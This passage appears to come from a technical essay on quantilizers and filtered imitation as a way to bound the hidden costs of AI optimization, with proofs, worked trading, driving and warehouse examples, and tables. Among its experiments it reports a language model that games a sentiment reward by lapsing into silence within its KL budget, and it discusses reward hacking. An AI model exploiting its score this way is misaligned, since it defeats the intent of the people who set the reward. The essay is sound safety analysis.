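In the middle row, the KL budget allows the event to become about 203,000 times as likely as before. The natural logarithm of that ratio is only 12.2, and the event happens in about a fifth of cases, so it adds about 2.5 nats to the average. Everything else becomes slightly less likely, which subtracts about 0.2 nats. A budget of 2.30 nats keeps an event's probability below 1 percent only if its base probability is less than about one in 10¹⁰².

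The KL divergence is an average of log ratios, while the cap limits the largest ratio. Because an average can't exceed the maximum, a cap of 10 keeps the divergence to at most ln 10, or about 2.30 nats. However, a policy with a divergence of 2.30 nats can still have arbitrarily large ratios for some actions. This difference is easy to overlook with a quantilizer because every kept action has the same ratio, so the average equals the maximum.

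Rényi divergences, a family of measures for which Mroueh also gives bounds, show this. They have an adjustable order, and higher orders give more weight to large ratios. Order 1 is the KL divergence, and as the order increases without limit, the divergence approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio. For best-of-10, the divergence is 1.40 nats at order 1 and 1.66 at order 2, and it approaches 2.30 as the order increases. For a top-tenth quantilizer, it is 2.30 at every order.

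Some other measures protect even less than KL. One is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. A limit of 0.01 on this distance allows a system to take an action 1 percent of the time even if no person would ever take it. Cohen and colleagues prefer KL for this reason.

The estimated KL divergence can miss large changes in behavior. Gui and colleagues found that the lengths of a language model's responses varied widely in ways the estimate didn't reflect. They also point out that developers have to estimate the divergence from a limited sample. If a model gives a one-in-a-million response 0.1 percent of the time, a sample of 500 responses will probably not include it.

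A divergence can also look small because it is spread over a long output. Cohen and colleagues trained a language model to play a teacher in conversation with a student, with a reward for positive sentiment in the student's replies. The original model, Mixtral, played the student. They allowed a total divergence of 20 nats over a conversation of 256 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), which is less than 0.08 nats per token. In the transcripts, the teacher used much of the allowed divergence early on to switch to saying nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the sentiment model rated as neutral, and continued silence added very little divergence. When another language model compared transcripts, it preferred those from the original model about 89 percent of the time.

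A filter that keeps one demonstration in 485 million has a divergence of 20 nats. A density ratio cap of 485 million would have done little to prevent the silence, because when a policy does nearly the same thing every time, its average log ratio is close to its largest. The cap protects far better than the KL budget against occasional bad behavior, but neither protects much with limits this large.

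The difference is greatest for harms that are extremely rare and extremely large. Kwa and colleagues prove that if a quantity has a heavy-tailed distribution, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential, a distribution with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original can have an arbitrarily large mean. Hidden cost could be heavy-tailed. Suppose that an accident costing a million dollars has a base probability of one in a trillion, and so adds a ten-thousandth of a cent to the average cost. Raising its probability to one in 100,000 adds ten dollars, with a divergence of only 0.00015 nats. If accidents a thousand times as costly are a million times rarer, raising their probability instead can add the same ten dollars with an even smaller divergence.

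Kwa and colleagues show that a limit on the divergence does limit the mean when the tails are light. A designer who relies on a KL budget therefore has to know how the worst harms are distributed, and demonstrations provide little evidence about accidents that happen once in a trillion actions. With the top-tenth filter, the million-dollar accident can add at most a thousandth of a cent to the expected cost of an action.

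## The bound on hidden costs

A top-tenth filter can make the million-dollar accident at most ten times as likely, so it can add at most nine times what the accident already added to the average cost. The same cap works for every harm at once. Let c be any hidden cost that is never negative. No action has a probability above D(a)/p under Q, so

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{D(a)}{p}\,c(a) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_D[c]}{p}.$$

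This is Taylor's cost bound. In MIRI's summary, a quantilizer's expected cost is at most 10 times that of the base distribution when p = 0.1, and at most 100 times when p = 0.01. The middle step replaces each probability with a larger one, which can't lower the sum as long as c is never negative. The step fails for hidden benefits, which are negative costs.

Designers don't have to know what c is, or even what kinds of harm it includes. They need only its average under human behavior, or an upper limit k on that average. Carey calls demonstrations "k-adequate" when they meet this limit. His reasoning is that a good teacher may leave something out of the instructions, but then has to show it in the demonstrations. For k-adequate demonstrations, the quantilizer's real worth satisfies

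$$\mathbb{E}_Q[U - c] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_Q[U] - \frac{k}{p}.$$

### When the bound is exact

Every human action is either above the cut or below it. If the cut falls between two actions, the average human cost is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_D[c] = p\,\mathbb{E}_Q[c] + (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{discarded}}[c].$$

Leaving out the last term gives the bound again, so the bound is exact when the discarded actions have zero cost.

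Suppose that in the trading example, flooding the exchange with fake orders does hidden damage of 200 (in thousands of dollars, like the profits), betting with borrowed money does 20, following a rumor does 24, and everything else does none. The human traders then have an average hidden cost of 0.01 × 200 + 0.04 × 20 + 0.05 × 24 = 4. The quantilizer with p = 0.2 has an average hidden cost of 0.05 × 200 + 0.20 × 20 = 14, which is below the bound of 4 / 0.2 = 20. If following a rumor did no damage, the human average would be 2.8 and the bound would be 2.8 / 0.2 = 14, equal to the quantilizer's cost.

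Even with a hidden cost of 14, the quantilizer has a higher real worth than the human traders or a maximizer. Its average profit of 39.5 leaves a real worth of 25.5, while the human traders make 16.9 and are worth 12.9. A maximizer makes 100 every day but does 200 in damage, so its real worth is −100.

The hidden cost can also fall, as it would if rumors were the only harmful trades, because the filter would remove them all. If harm were unrelated to profit, the average cost would not change. Cost grows by the full factor of 1/p only if the harmful actions are exactly the ones the scorer rates highest, as happens when a strategy makes money by causing a crash.

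As with the density ratio, the relevant p is the fraction kept in the context where the system acts. In the earlier example of a single filter over easy and hard cases, expected cost therefore grows by a factor of 500 instead of 10.

### Why a hard cutoff is the best rule

The proof uses only the cap on the density ratio, so the bound also holds for every other rule with the same cap. Taylor proved that none of these rules has a higher expected score than the quantilizer.

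To see why, think of D(a)/p as the most probability that a rule may give to action a. A designer has a total probability of 1 to hand out and wants the highest average score. The best plan is to give the top-scoring action its maximum, then the next one its maximum, and so on until nothing is left, which produces the quantilizer. For a proof, let S be any other distribution with the same cap, and let m be the score at the cut. Then

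$$\mathbb{E}_Q[U] - \mathbb{E}_S[U] = \sum_a \big(Q(a) - S(a)\big)\big(U(a) - m\big) \;\ge\; 0.$$

Subtracting m doesn't change the sum, because the probabilities in Q and in S both add up to 1. Above the cut, Q gives each action its maximum probability, so neither factor is negative. Below the cut, Q gives each action zero probability, so neither factor is positive. At the cut, the second factor is zero. No term of the sum is negative, so S can't beat Q.

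In the trading example, best-of-5 sampling has the same cap of 5 as the quantilizer with p = 0.2. It earns 35.8 on average, and the quantilizer earns 39.5.

The other half of the argument explains why designers should want a cap at all. Suppose they know that people's average hidden cost is at most k and know nothing else about it. For any rule S, imagine an opponent who may choose the cost function within that limit. The opponent does best to find the action whose probability S has raised by the largest factor and put all the cost there. A cost of k/D(a) on that one action keeps the human average at k, and under S the average becomes

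$$S(a)\cdot\frac{k}{D(a)} = k\,\frac{S(a)}{D(a)}.$$

So the worst case for any rule is k times its largest density ratio. A rule with a worst case of at most k/p must therefore keep every ratio at most 1/p, and the quantilizer has the highest expected score of all such rules. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* starts from the same problem, in which the designer wants the highest score while controlling an unknown cost whose average under a reference distribution has a known limit.

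In the trading example, also dropping the very top of the range, where the most suspicious actions often are, would lower average profit without improving the worst case. The designer would discard the fake orders and give their 5 percent to the next action down, selling a weak holding early. Average profit would fall from 39.5 to 35.75, and the opponent could put the cost on researched purchases instead, which are still five times as likely as among people. Dropping the top makes sense only for someone who knows more about the hidden costs than their average. A reply to the LessWrong question *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* argues that cutting off the top can be the best choice if the score gets worse as a guide faster than the standard assumption allows.

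### Rules that settle on one action

A maximizer takes its highest-scoring action with probability 1, so the density ratio of that action is 1/D(a). The ratio is 100 for the fake orders and a million for an action that people take one time in a million. If no person ever takes the action, no bound exists, because the opponent can make its cost arbitrarily large without changing the human average.

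Adding a preference for human-like actions to the score doesn't solve this. Suppose a program picks the action with the highest value of U(a) + λ log D(a), where λ sets how much an action's frequency among people counts. With λ = 20, the program still floods the exchange with fake orders every day. With λ = 30, it buys a researched stock every day. People make this sensible trade on only 15% of days, so the program makes it 1/0.15 = 6.7 times as often, and any hidden cost grows by the same factor. The program earns 30 on average, while a quantilizer with p = 0.15 has the same worst case and earns 42.7.

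Such programs do far worse when actions vary continuously. A driver can turn the wheel to any angle, and each exact angle has a probability of zero. Carey points out that any rule that picks a single action then has no lower limit on its performance, including every algorithm that picks the action with the best weighted sum of score and resemblance to human behavior. A filter avoids this problem by keeping a range of angles with a total probability of p and picking one at random.

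The protection thus depends on randomness. An opponent who knows the quantilizer's rule still can't know which action it will take next. Designers can lose this protection by accident if they train a clone on filtered demonstrations and then have it always take its most likely action. In the trading example at p = 0.2, that clone would buy a researched stock every day, with a density ratio of 6.7 instead of 5. With thousands of possible actions, the ratio could be in the thousands.

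### Choosing p

A smaller p raises the average score but also raises the limit on hidden cost. To compare the two, designers need to know how quickly the score improves. Animal breeders have long needed the same number, because they keep the best few animals of each generation and want to predict how far above average those animals are. They call it selection intensity, and measure it in standard deviations. For normally distributed scores, the draft textbook chapter *Truncation and Threshold Selection* (2013) gives it as

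$$i(p) = \frac{\varphi(x_p)}{p},$$

where $x_p$ is the cutoff in standard deviations above the mean and φ is the height of the normal curve there.

The second column below uses values from Groen Kennisnet's *9.5.1 Appendix*, a breeders' table on a Dutch wiki about farming and food. The other columns assume that people's average hidden cost is 0.05 in the same units. Zero is the average human score.

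| Fraction kept | Mean score of what is kept | Limit on hidden cost | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 20% | 1.40 | 0.25 | 1.15 |
| 10% | 1.755 | 0.50 | 1.255 |
| 5% | 2.06 | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 5.00 | −2.33 |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 50.00 | −46.63 |

The guaranteed value peaks at about 1.26, when p is just over 10 percent. Lowering p from 10 percent to 1 percent adds 0.91 standard deviations to the score and 4.5 to the possible cost. At 1 percent, the guarantee is far worse than plain imitation's.

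Designers can find the peak for any distribution of scores by lowering the cut as long as the next action scores more than the current guaranteed value. This works because the guaranteed value is an average over the kept actions, with a fixed amount k taken from their total, so adding an action raises it only if the action scores above it. With k = 4 in the trading example, the guarantee at p = 0.2 is 39.5 − 20 = 19.5. Selling a weak holding early scores 25, so including it raises the guarantee to 21.3 at p = 0.3. Rebalancing scores only 20, so including it would lower the guarantee.

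The best p depends heavily on the human cost. For normal scores, the rule gives these values:

| Average human cost, k | Best fraction to keep | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 31% | 0.49 |
| 0.05 | 10.5% | 1.26 |
| 0.01 | 2.6% | 1.94 |
| 0.001 | 0.33% | 2.72 |

Nobody knows k precisely, since it is the average of a cost that the scorer doesn't measure. Because of this uncertainty, it is safer to keep too much than too little. Suppose the true value of k is 0.05. Designers who believe it is 0.01 will keep 2.6 percent and have a guaranteed value of only 0.40. Designers who overestimate k by the same factor, at 0.25, will keep about 36 percent and have a guaranteed value of 0.89.

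These figures all assume the worst case. If hidden cost were unrelated to the score, it would stay at 0.05 whatever the filter kept, and real worth would be 2.62 when keeping 1 percent and 1.71 when keeping 10 percent. Designers who keep 10 percent would then give up 0.91 to guard against the possibility that the highest scores come from harmful actions. The gains also assume that scores are normally distributed. With a pass-or-fail score that 30 percent of attempts pass, keeping less than 30 percent can't raise the average any further.

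Developers who penalize divergence from an original model, instead of filtering, face a similar choice when they set the penalty's weight. According to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), if the original model performs poorly, a heavy penalty keeps the new model from becoming much better, and a light penalty lets it exploit errors in the score. In a quantilizer, p takes the place of this weight, and designers who know k can use p to calculate the largest possible hidden cost.

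### Repeated rounds

If designers filter and clone repeatedly, the base distribution for each round is the previous model's behavior, so the caps multiply. If Q₁, Q₂ and Q₃ are the distributions after each round, then

$$Q_3(a) \;\le\; \frac{Q_2(a)}{p} \;\le\; \frac{Q_1(a)}{p^2} \;\le\; \frac{D(a)}{p^3}.$$

With p = 0.1, three rounds of filtering can raise hidden cost to 1,000 times the human level. If the clones are perfect and each action always gets the same score, three rounds are equivalent to one filter that keeps the top 0.1 percent of human behavior. In the first table, the guaranteed value falls from 1.255 after one round to −2.33 after two and −46.63 after three.

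Repeated rounds make such extreme selection easier. To get 1,000 training examples from the top 0.1 percent in one step, designers would need a million human demonstrations. With three rounds that each keep the top 10 percent, they need only 10,000 human demonstrations and 20,000 attempts by the models. Few teams could afford a million demonstrations, and the expense would be a warning that p had become very small. Repeated rounds remove that warning, because designers never see a fraction below 10 percent.

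Goschin, Weinstein and Littman (2013), in *The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles*, study an optimizer that works similarly. The cross-entropy method repeatedly draws candidate solutions from a distribution, evaluates them, and shifts the distribution toward the best ones. A designer who filters and clones for enough rounds is therefore running an optimizer, even if each round looks like cautious imitation.

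The product is only an upper limit, and with noisy scores the real change can be far smaller. In Russo's example of two almost identical slot machines, each round keeps only the wins and discards about half the attempts. After 100 rounds, the upper limit on the density ratio is about 10³⁰, but the player has gone from using the better machine 50 percent of the time to 88 percent, a ratio of 1.76.

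Designers who want several rounds without weakening the guarantee can make each round less selective. Three rounds that each keep 46 percent have about the same overall cap as one round that keeps 10 percent.

### Defending against every cost function

The imagined opponent may choose any cost function, including one that is zero everywhere except on a single arbitrary action. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, commented that this makes the problem intractable in general. No efficient algorithm is likely to sample from the quantilizer's distribution in every case, or to do well against such an opponent. It is also unclear how to train a system for the task. Even if a model of manageable size were a good quantilizer, developers couldn't compute its worst-case cost, so they would have no objective to train it on.

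He suggested limiting the opponent to cost functions that a model can learn and compute efficiently. Developers could then train two models together, one to choose high-scoring actions and the other to find a cost function on which those actions do much worse than human ones. He thought this was close to existing methods of learning from demonstrations and practical enough to test.

A reply to Christiano's comment proposed a variant in which the second model bets on whether an action came from the AI or from the base distribution of human actions. If the model sees equal numbers of both, and a bet on the AI wins one dollar when right and loses ten when wrong, it profits only on actions that the AI takes more than ten times as often as people do. An AI that leaves it no profitable bets stays within a cap of 10. Christiano agreed that he had meant something like this, and noted that this variant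 also protects only against learnable costs, because the second model has to learn which actions to bet on.

The same reply pointed out that none of this is necessary if p is not too small, since a system can draw samples and compare their scores. Christiano was thinking of cases where drawing 1/p samples takes too long. A reply in a comment thread in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, still calls training a quantilizer an open problem. Filtered imitation directly answers this at p = 0.1 if the clone is accurate, but not at p = 10⁻⁹, because almost no collection of demonstrations would contain a single example from the kept set.

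Bounding only a narrower class of costs could also allow better performance. Suppose hidden cost depends only on the steering angle to the nearest degree, so designers can treat all the angles within a degree as one action. If people steer within a particular degree 20 percent of the time, a program that always picks the same angle inside it increases hidden cost at most fivefold, even though no such bound holds for arbitrary cost functions.

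The drawback is that some harms follow no pattern a model could learn. Suppose an order for 4,417 shares triggers a bug in an exchange's software. Nobody knows about the bug, and nothing else distinguishes this order from one for 4,416 shares. A system that guards only against learnable costs might place the order every day, whereas a top-tenth quantilizer would place it at most ten times as often as people do.

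## What the bound assumes about the people who are imitated

Limiting the order for 4,417 shares to ten times the rate at which people place it is safe only if people hardly ever place it. The cost bound is a multiple of the average human cost, so it can't be lower than that average. The bound also assumes that harm is the only thing the score leaves out, that human behavior follows a definite distribution, and that the harm from one decision doesn't depend on the others.

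### How costly ordinary behavior is

Carey writes the unmeasured part of an action's worth as an "implicit reward", I(a), which can be positive or negative. The action's real worth is U(a) + I(a), and if the score leaves out only harm, I is simply −c. In this notation, k-adequate demonstrations satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim D}[I(a)] \ge -k.$$

The score can leave out any number of possible mistakes as long as the people being imitated rarely make them, but it has to cover the mistakes they make often. Suppose that a company scores delivery drivers on speed alone. If drivers break the speed limit on 30 percent of trips, and those are the fastest trips, a filter that keeps the top 20 percent keeps only speeding, and the clone speeds on every trip. The score also ignores driving the wrong way down a motorway, but if people do that on one trip in ten million, the filter can raise the rate to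 at most one in two million. So the company has to add speeding to the score but can leave out wrong-way driving. It can find the common mistakes by watching the recordings, which is much easier than imagining everything a maximizer might try.

The worst harms are too rare to show up in the recordings. A thousand trips without a fatal crash show only, at 95 percent confidence, that the fatal crash rate is below about 3 in 1,000. If a fatal crash counts as a loss of $10 million, k could be as high as $30,000 per trip. For driving, designers can get a far better estimate from accident statistics, which cover billions of ordinary trips. They have no such record for a job that people have only just started doing, or for harms that nobody traces to their cause.

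The average harm people cause also depends on their surroundings. A nurse who writes down the wrong dose may do no damage because a pharmacist catches the error. If a hospital replaces the nurse with a clone and then dismisses the pharmacist, the same error does more harm than it did when the nurse made it, and the old value of k no longer applies.

Some jobs have a high average cost even when people do them normally. According to MIRI, Taylor showed that quantilizers perform poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. The breeders' formula gives a rough idea of how quickly filtering loses its advantage over plain imitation. If the average human cost equals one standard deviation of a normally distributed score, the best fraction to keep is about 82 percent, and the guaranteed value is −0.90, compared with −1 for plain imitation.

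### When the score leaves out benefits

People also do good that no score records. To find out what this does to the guarantee, Carey defines a robust reward problem, which consists of the available actions, the score U, the human distribution D, and a set of implicit rewards that might be the true one. The designer chooses a strategy S, and an opponent then chooses the worst k-adequate implicit reward in the set. The designer wants the strategy that does best against this opponent:

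$$\max_S \; \min_{I} \; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim S}[U(a) + I(a)].$$

The answer depends on how good or bad the unmeasured part can be.

**Limited benefit, unlimited harm.** Suppose no action has an unmeasured benefit above b. Taylor's original setting is b = 0. One of Carey's test tasks, a pinball game, also belongs here, because the only thing missing from the score is a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers. For larger b, the quantity b − I(a) is never negative, so the cost bound applies to it, and its human average is at most b + k. Rearranging gives Carey's version of the guarantee:

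$$\mathbb{E}_Q[U + I] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_Q[U] - \frac{k}{p} - \frac{1-p}{p}\,b.$$

The quantilizer with the best p still has the best guarantee of any strategy, but the last term can greatly reduce that guarantee. In the trading example with k = 4 and p = 0.2, the guarantee was 19.5. If each action might also have an unmeasured benefit of up to 5, it falls to −0.5, because these benefits can offset harm in the human average. If the discarded 80 percent of behavior is worth 5 more than its score, the kept 20 percent can be worth 40 less, and the human average is still only −4. The designer should then filter much less strictly. The best fraction to keep rises from 30 percent to 65 percent, which gives a guarantee of 15.5.

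Suppose instead that no action does more than b of unmeasured damage, but unmeasured benefits have no limit, as when a program trades from an account with a fixed deposit and can't hurt anyone else. A maximizer is then guaranteed its top score minus b, and an imitator is guaranteed the human average score minus k. A quantilizer's guarantee can be lower than both, because the opponent can assign the full loss b to every kept action and keep the average human damage within k by assigning an enormous benefit to a discarded one. In the traders example with b = 20, the guarantee is 80 for the maximizer, 19.5 for the quantilizer at p = 0.2, and 12.9 for the imitator. With b = 200, these become −100, −160.5 and 12.9.

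(Carey's theorem states that no strategy can guarantee more than either of the two extremes. His proof shows something slightly weaker, which is that every strategy's worst case is at most a weighted average of the two, so it can't beat the better one.)

**No limit either way.** Here only exact imitation has any guarantee. A strategy that differs from D at all must take some action a₊ more often than people do and another, a₋, less often. The opponent picks a number α, gives a₊ an implicit reward of −α/D(a₊), and gives a₋ a reward of α/D(a₋). These cancel in the human average, but under S they add up to

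$$-\alpha\left(\frac{S(a_+)}{D(a_+)} - \frac{S(a_-)}{D(a_-)}\right),$$

which the opponent can make as bad as it likes by raising α. Even a filter that discards only the worst 1 percent of demonstrations has no guarantee in this case.

| What the score may leave out | Best guarantee | Its value |
|---|---|---|
| Any harm, benefit up to b | Quantilizer | Average score of kept actions − k/p − b(1 − p)/p |
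| Harm up to b, any benefit | Maximizer or imitator | The larger of top score − b and average human score − k |
| Any harm, any benefit | Imitator | Average human score − k |

The missing benefits can be ordinary. A city might score building inspectors on inspections completed per day. Once in a thousand inspections, an inspector follows a hunch, spends the afternoon opening up a wall, and finds a fault that would have caused $5 million of damage. Averaged over all inspections, these hunches are worth $5,000 per inspection. But the inspections where they happen always score near the bottom, so a filter that keeps the fastest half removes all of them.

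Carey's worst cases rely on k being a net figure, in which large harms and large benefits cancel. They are less severe if designers also know that the harm alone averages at most h among people. The original proof then works with h in place of k, however large the benefits are, because a benefit can't be worth less than zero. The system's unmeasured value is therefore at least −h/p. Filtering can also lose the unmeasured benefits that people provided, but this loss is at most their average, which is $5,000 for the inspectors.

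Designers can also preserve some of each benefit by mixing unfiltered demonstrations back in. If a random sample of ordinary behavior makes up 20 percent of the training set, the ideal clone shows every rare good habit at least 20 percent as often as the people it imitates. At p = 0.1, the cap on the density ratio falls slightly, from 10 to 8.2, but the average score falls too. If someone notices that a benefit has disappeared, the designers can switch the system off and add the benefit to the score. This second remedy doesn't help with benefits nobody knew about, which are arguably the ones to worry about.

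### What the human distribution is

Suppose a model could predict one clerk perfectly and, for any particular complaint, assigned a probability of 99.9 percent to a refund and 0.1 percent to an apology. A quantilizer over her behavior would have almost nothing to select from. With p = 0.1, it would still give a refund at least 99 percent of the time, even if the apology scored far higher. A worse model would show more spread, but the extra spread would come from the model's uncertainty and tell us little about the clerk.

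One reply is that the clerk could easily have done something else. People overlook many good plans only because they never think of them. So designers could vary things that influence what she thinks of, such as the order of the options on her screen or a word she has just read, and use the resulting distribution of actions. This works only if the variation has no bearing on which action is right. Designers could change a room's temperature to vary most decisions, for example, but not the decision whether to wear a jacket, because that should depend on the temperature.

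I think that's a decent answer for a hypothetical perfect predictor.

Filtered imitation depends on it less, because the filter works on recordings, and recordings of many people in similar situations already vary. The designers then determine D by choosing the model's inputs. If the model's only input is the complaint, D covers everything the firm's clerks do with such complaints. If the input also includes the clerk's name, the time of day and how long she has been working, D narrows toward a single prediction.

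Spread in a clone's output that comes from ignorance about what people would do matters more when designers filter that output. Cohen and colleagues point out that an imitator learning from limited data gives some probability to anything it can't rule out. Requiring a system to stay close to such an imitator therefore excludes actions that people are known never to take, but allows others that they might never take.

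Even real variation in people's actions may not offer alternatives worth choosing between. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) treats this variation as error around the action a person intended. In one example, a simulated human should output |s| − 0.5 in situation s but misses by a random amount between −0.5 and 0.5. Ordinary cloning fits the noisy data closely and learns a needlessly complicated rule. The paper's method can replace each recorded action with a nearby one, and it favors replacements that a confident, consistent policy can explain.

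Filtering the same data can instead select for a mistake. If the score happens to favor larger outputs, the top tenth contains only errors between 0.4 and 0.5, so the clone overshoots by 0.45 on average in every situation, although the human's errors averaged zero. The bound still holds, since the mean squared error rises about 2.4 times, well under the limit of 10. Removing the noise first would avoid the mistake, but it would leave a single action per situation, without the randomness that the bound needs.

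The effect of filtering also depends on whether the variation lies between people or within one person. Suppose ten packers in a warehouse each supply 100 recordings, scored on speed, and the fastest packer skips the safety check on every parcel. A filter that keeps the top tenth of the pool may keep only her 100 recordings, which raises the share of skipped checks from 10 percent to 100 percent. A filter that keeps each packer's ten best recordings leaves the share at 10 percent. But if all ten packers skip the check on a tenth of their parcels, and those are their fastest, filtering within each person also produces a clone that always skips it. Both filters stay within the cap of 10, so which one is safer depends on whether the harm comes from unusual people or from things ordinary people occasionally do.

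The two filters also improve performance differently. Suppose that in a large warehouse, speed varies equally between packers and from day to day, with a standard deviation of 1 for each. The fastest tenth of all recordings is then about 2.5 above average, half from selecting skilled packers and half from selecting good days. If a day was good because the packer thought of a better method, the clone can learn that method. If it was good because the parcels happened to be light, the clone gets only the half that comes from skill, and filtering within each packer would gain nothing.

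### Many copies and long-run effects

The bound limits the expected damage from one decision, but a company may run thousands of copies of the same model. If the damage from each action doesn't depend on what the other copies do, the expected damage from ten thousand decisions is at most ten thousand times k/p, even if all the copies make the same choice.

The damage one person's action does often depends on what others do. Suppose each of 10,000 traders independently has a 1 percent chance of selling a stock on a given morning. About 100 sell, and the market can absorb up to 500 sellers without a crash. If selling scores well, a top-tenth quantilizer has a 10 percent chance of selling. If copies of it replace all the traders, about 1,000 sell. The market then crashes almost every morning, which it almost never did with human traders, even though no copy is more than ten times as likely to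 sell as a person.

The copies here choose independently, but correlated choices are worse. If 100 copies share one random number, so that they all sell or all hold, the chance that they all sell is 10 percent, compared with one in 10²⁰⁰ for 100 independent human traders. Giving each copy its own random numbers removes that danger, but the copies still share a policy and often read the same news. People are not fully independent either, as bank runs show. Designers would therefore need to know how people behave jointly, which recordings of individuals don't show.

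The best available protection is probably to deploy few copies at first. If copies replace only a tenth of the 10,000 traders, about 190 people and copies sell, which the market can absorb. The expected number of sellers passes 500 when copies replace about 44 percent. But nobody knows in advance where such thresholds are. Sequential decisions cause a related problem, and MIRI notes that Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

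Long-run effects are another problem for the bound. A trivial act, such as delaying a stranger by a minute, may change who meets whom and eventually change the future enormously, for better or worse. If all of this counts as unmeasured value, every action falls under Carey's case where unmeasured value has no limit in either direction, and only imitation has a guarantee. But for most such effects, there is no reason to expect a connection with the score. The filter would then leave their average unchanged, even though nobody can prove a worst-case limit.

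Long-run effects that correlate with the score are more worrying. Suppose a clinic scores doctors on how satisfied patients are a week later, and patients like to leave with a prescription for antibiotics. Each unnecessary prescription slightly increases bacterial resistance, which harms other patients years later. Recordings of the doctors' work don't show this harm, so an estimate of k from those recordings would omit it. If a clone trained on the highest-rated consultations replaces doctors across a country, its extra prescriptions all increase resistance, so their effects add up.

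## What changes when the quality scorer is wrong

The bound on expected cost is the same whether the quality scorer is good, random, mistaken or malicious, because the proof uses only how much behavior the filter keeps, regardless of which behaviors the score selects. For example, patient satisfaction is a poor measure of medical care, and a score that a drug company had tuned to favor its own antibiotic would be worse. With p = 0.1, neither score could make a clone prescribe antibiotics more than ten times as often as the doctors did.

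*Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (Gillen, 2023) proves this for any rule that multiplies action probabilities by weights and rescales them. The average weight divided by the largest weight replaces p. A filter gives weight 1 to what it keeps and 0 to the rest, so its ratio is p.

The table applies four scorers to the trading example with p = 0.2. The human traders have an average hidden cost of 4, so the limit is 20.

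| How the filter ranks recordings | Average profit | Hidden cost | Real worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| By profit, highest first | 39.5 | 14 | 25.5 |
| At random | 16.9 | 4 | 12.9 |
| By profit, lowest first | −0.5 | 6 | −6.5 |
| By hidden cost, highest first | 22.3 | 20 | 2.3 |

A saboteur who ranks trades by hidden cost can raise the cost to at most 20. The harmful trades make up 10 percent of human behavior, so all of them fit into the kept 20 percent, and harmless trades make up the rest. A bad scorer can't break this limit on cost, but it can easily make the system useless, because the real worth of the result ranges from 25.5 to −6.5.

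### The same bound within one dataset

The bound also holds exactly for any finite collection of demonstrations. If demonstration i had hidden cost $c_i$ and the filter keeps pN of the N demonstrations, then

$$\frac{1}{pN}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{kept}} c_i \;\le\; \frac{1}{pN}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i \;=\; \frac{\bar{c}}{p},$$

where $\bar{c}$ is the average cost over the whole collection. Suppose 1,000 deliveries did $5,000 of unrecorded damage in total, or $5 each. Any 100 of them did at most $5,000 of damage, or $50 each.

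This is plain arithmetic, with no assumption about how anyone sampled the deliveries. It therefore survives practices that ruin most statistical guarantees. Designers might train the scorer on the recordings it will rank, or try fifty scorers and use the one whose selection they like best. Either would make the scorer look more accurate than it is, but the limit of $50 covers every possible choice of 100 deliveries. (A clone's own mistakes can still add costs that the kept recordings don't have.)

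The limit applies to an average, so single results can be far worse. One delivery might have caused all $5,000 of the damage, and the filter might keep it. At most a tenth of the kept deliveries can have done $500 of damage or more, since eleven such deliveries would have done at least $5,500, more than the total.

The p in the bound is the fraction of recordings the filter actually keeps, and a faulty scorer can change it. If a software update lowers most scores, a threshold that used to pass 10 percent of recordings might pass 0.4 percent, which raises the factor from 10 to 250. Applying several filters in a row multiplies their factors, as repeated rounds do. Keeping the fastest 20 percent of calls, then the most polite 20 percent of those, then the 20 percent of those with the best customer ratings leaves 0.8 percent, for a factor of 125. Designers should therefore calculate p by dividing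 the number of demonstrations in the final training set by the number people originally recorded.

The bound also depends on how the people who produced the data behave, and they may change their behavior once they learn the scoring rule. Suppose a call center scores its agents on short calls, and agents hang up on 0.5 percent of customers. A filter that keeps the top-scoring tenth of calls can raise this to at most 5 percent. If managers then announce the rule and pay bonuses for high scores, agents might hang up on 15 percent of customers, and the filter could keep only those calls. The bound still holds, but it now multiplies a hang-up rate that agents have already raised to improve their scores, and p does not limit how far they raise it. Recordings from before anyone knew the rule avoid this problem, as does a score that has no effect on anyone's pay.

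### How much a score can overstate quality

The benefit of filtering does depend on the scorer. Let V(a) be an action's true quality, on the same scale as U, and let e be the scorer's root-mean-square error on human behavior, so that e² is the average of (U − V)² under D. The squared error is never negative, so the cost bound applies to it as it would to any hidden cost. An average also never exceeds the corresponding root mean square. Together these give

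$$\mathbb{E}_Q[U-V] \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_Q\big[(U-V)^2\big]} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}_D\big[(U-V)^2\big]}{p}} \;=\; \frac{e}{\sqrt{p}}.$$

A scorer with an error of 0.1 on ordinary behavior can overstate the quality of the kept set by 0.32 when p is 10 percent and by 1.0 when p is 1 percent. If quality runs from 0 to 1, then at 1 percent every kept demonstration could score 1 and have a true quality of 0.

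Suppose one student essay in a hundred is fluent nonsense that deserves 0, but an automatic grader gives it full marks, 1. The grader scores every other essay correctly, and none of them gets full marks. Its root-mean-square error is √(0.01 × 1²) = 0.1. A filter that keeps the top 1 percent keeps only nonsense, so the grader overstates the average quality of the kept essays by 1. If the filter keeps the top 10 percent instead (p = 0.1), a tenth of the kept essays are nonsense and the overstatement is only 0.1.

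The next table assumes normally distributed scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The guaranteed quality is the mean score minus e/√p. The last column shows the expected quality when e = 0.3, assuming the errors are also normal and independent of true quality.

| Fraction kept | Mean score | Guaranteed quality, e = 0.1 | Guaranteed quality, e = 0.3 | Expected quality, e = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
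| 50% | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| 10% | 1.755 | 1.44 | 0.81 | 1.60 |
| 2% | 2.42 | 1.71 | 0.30 | 2.20 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 1.67 | −0.33 | 2.43 |
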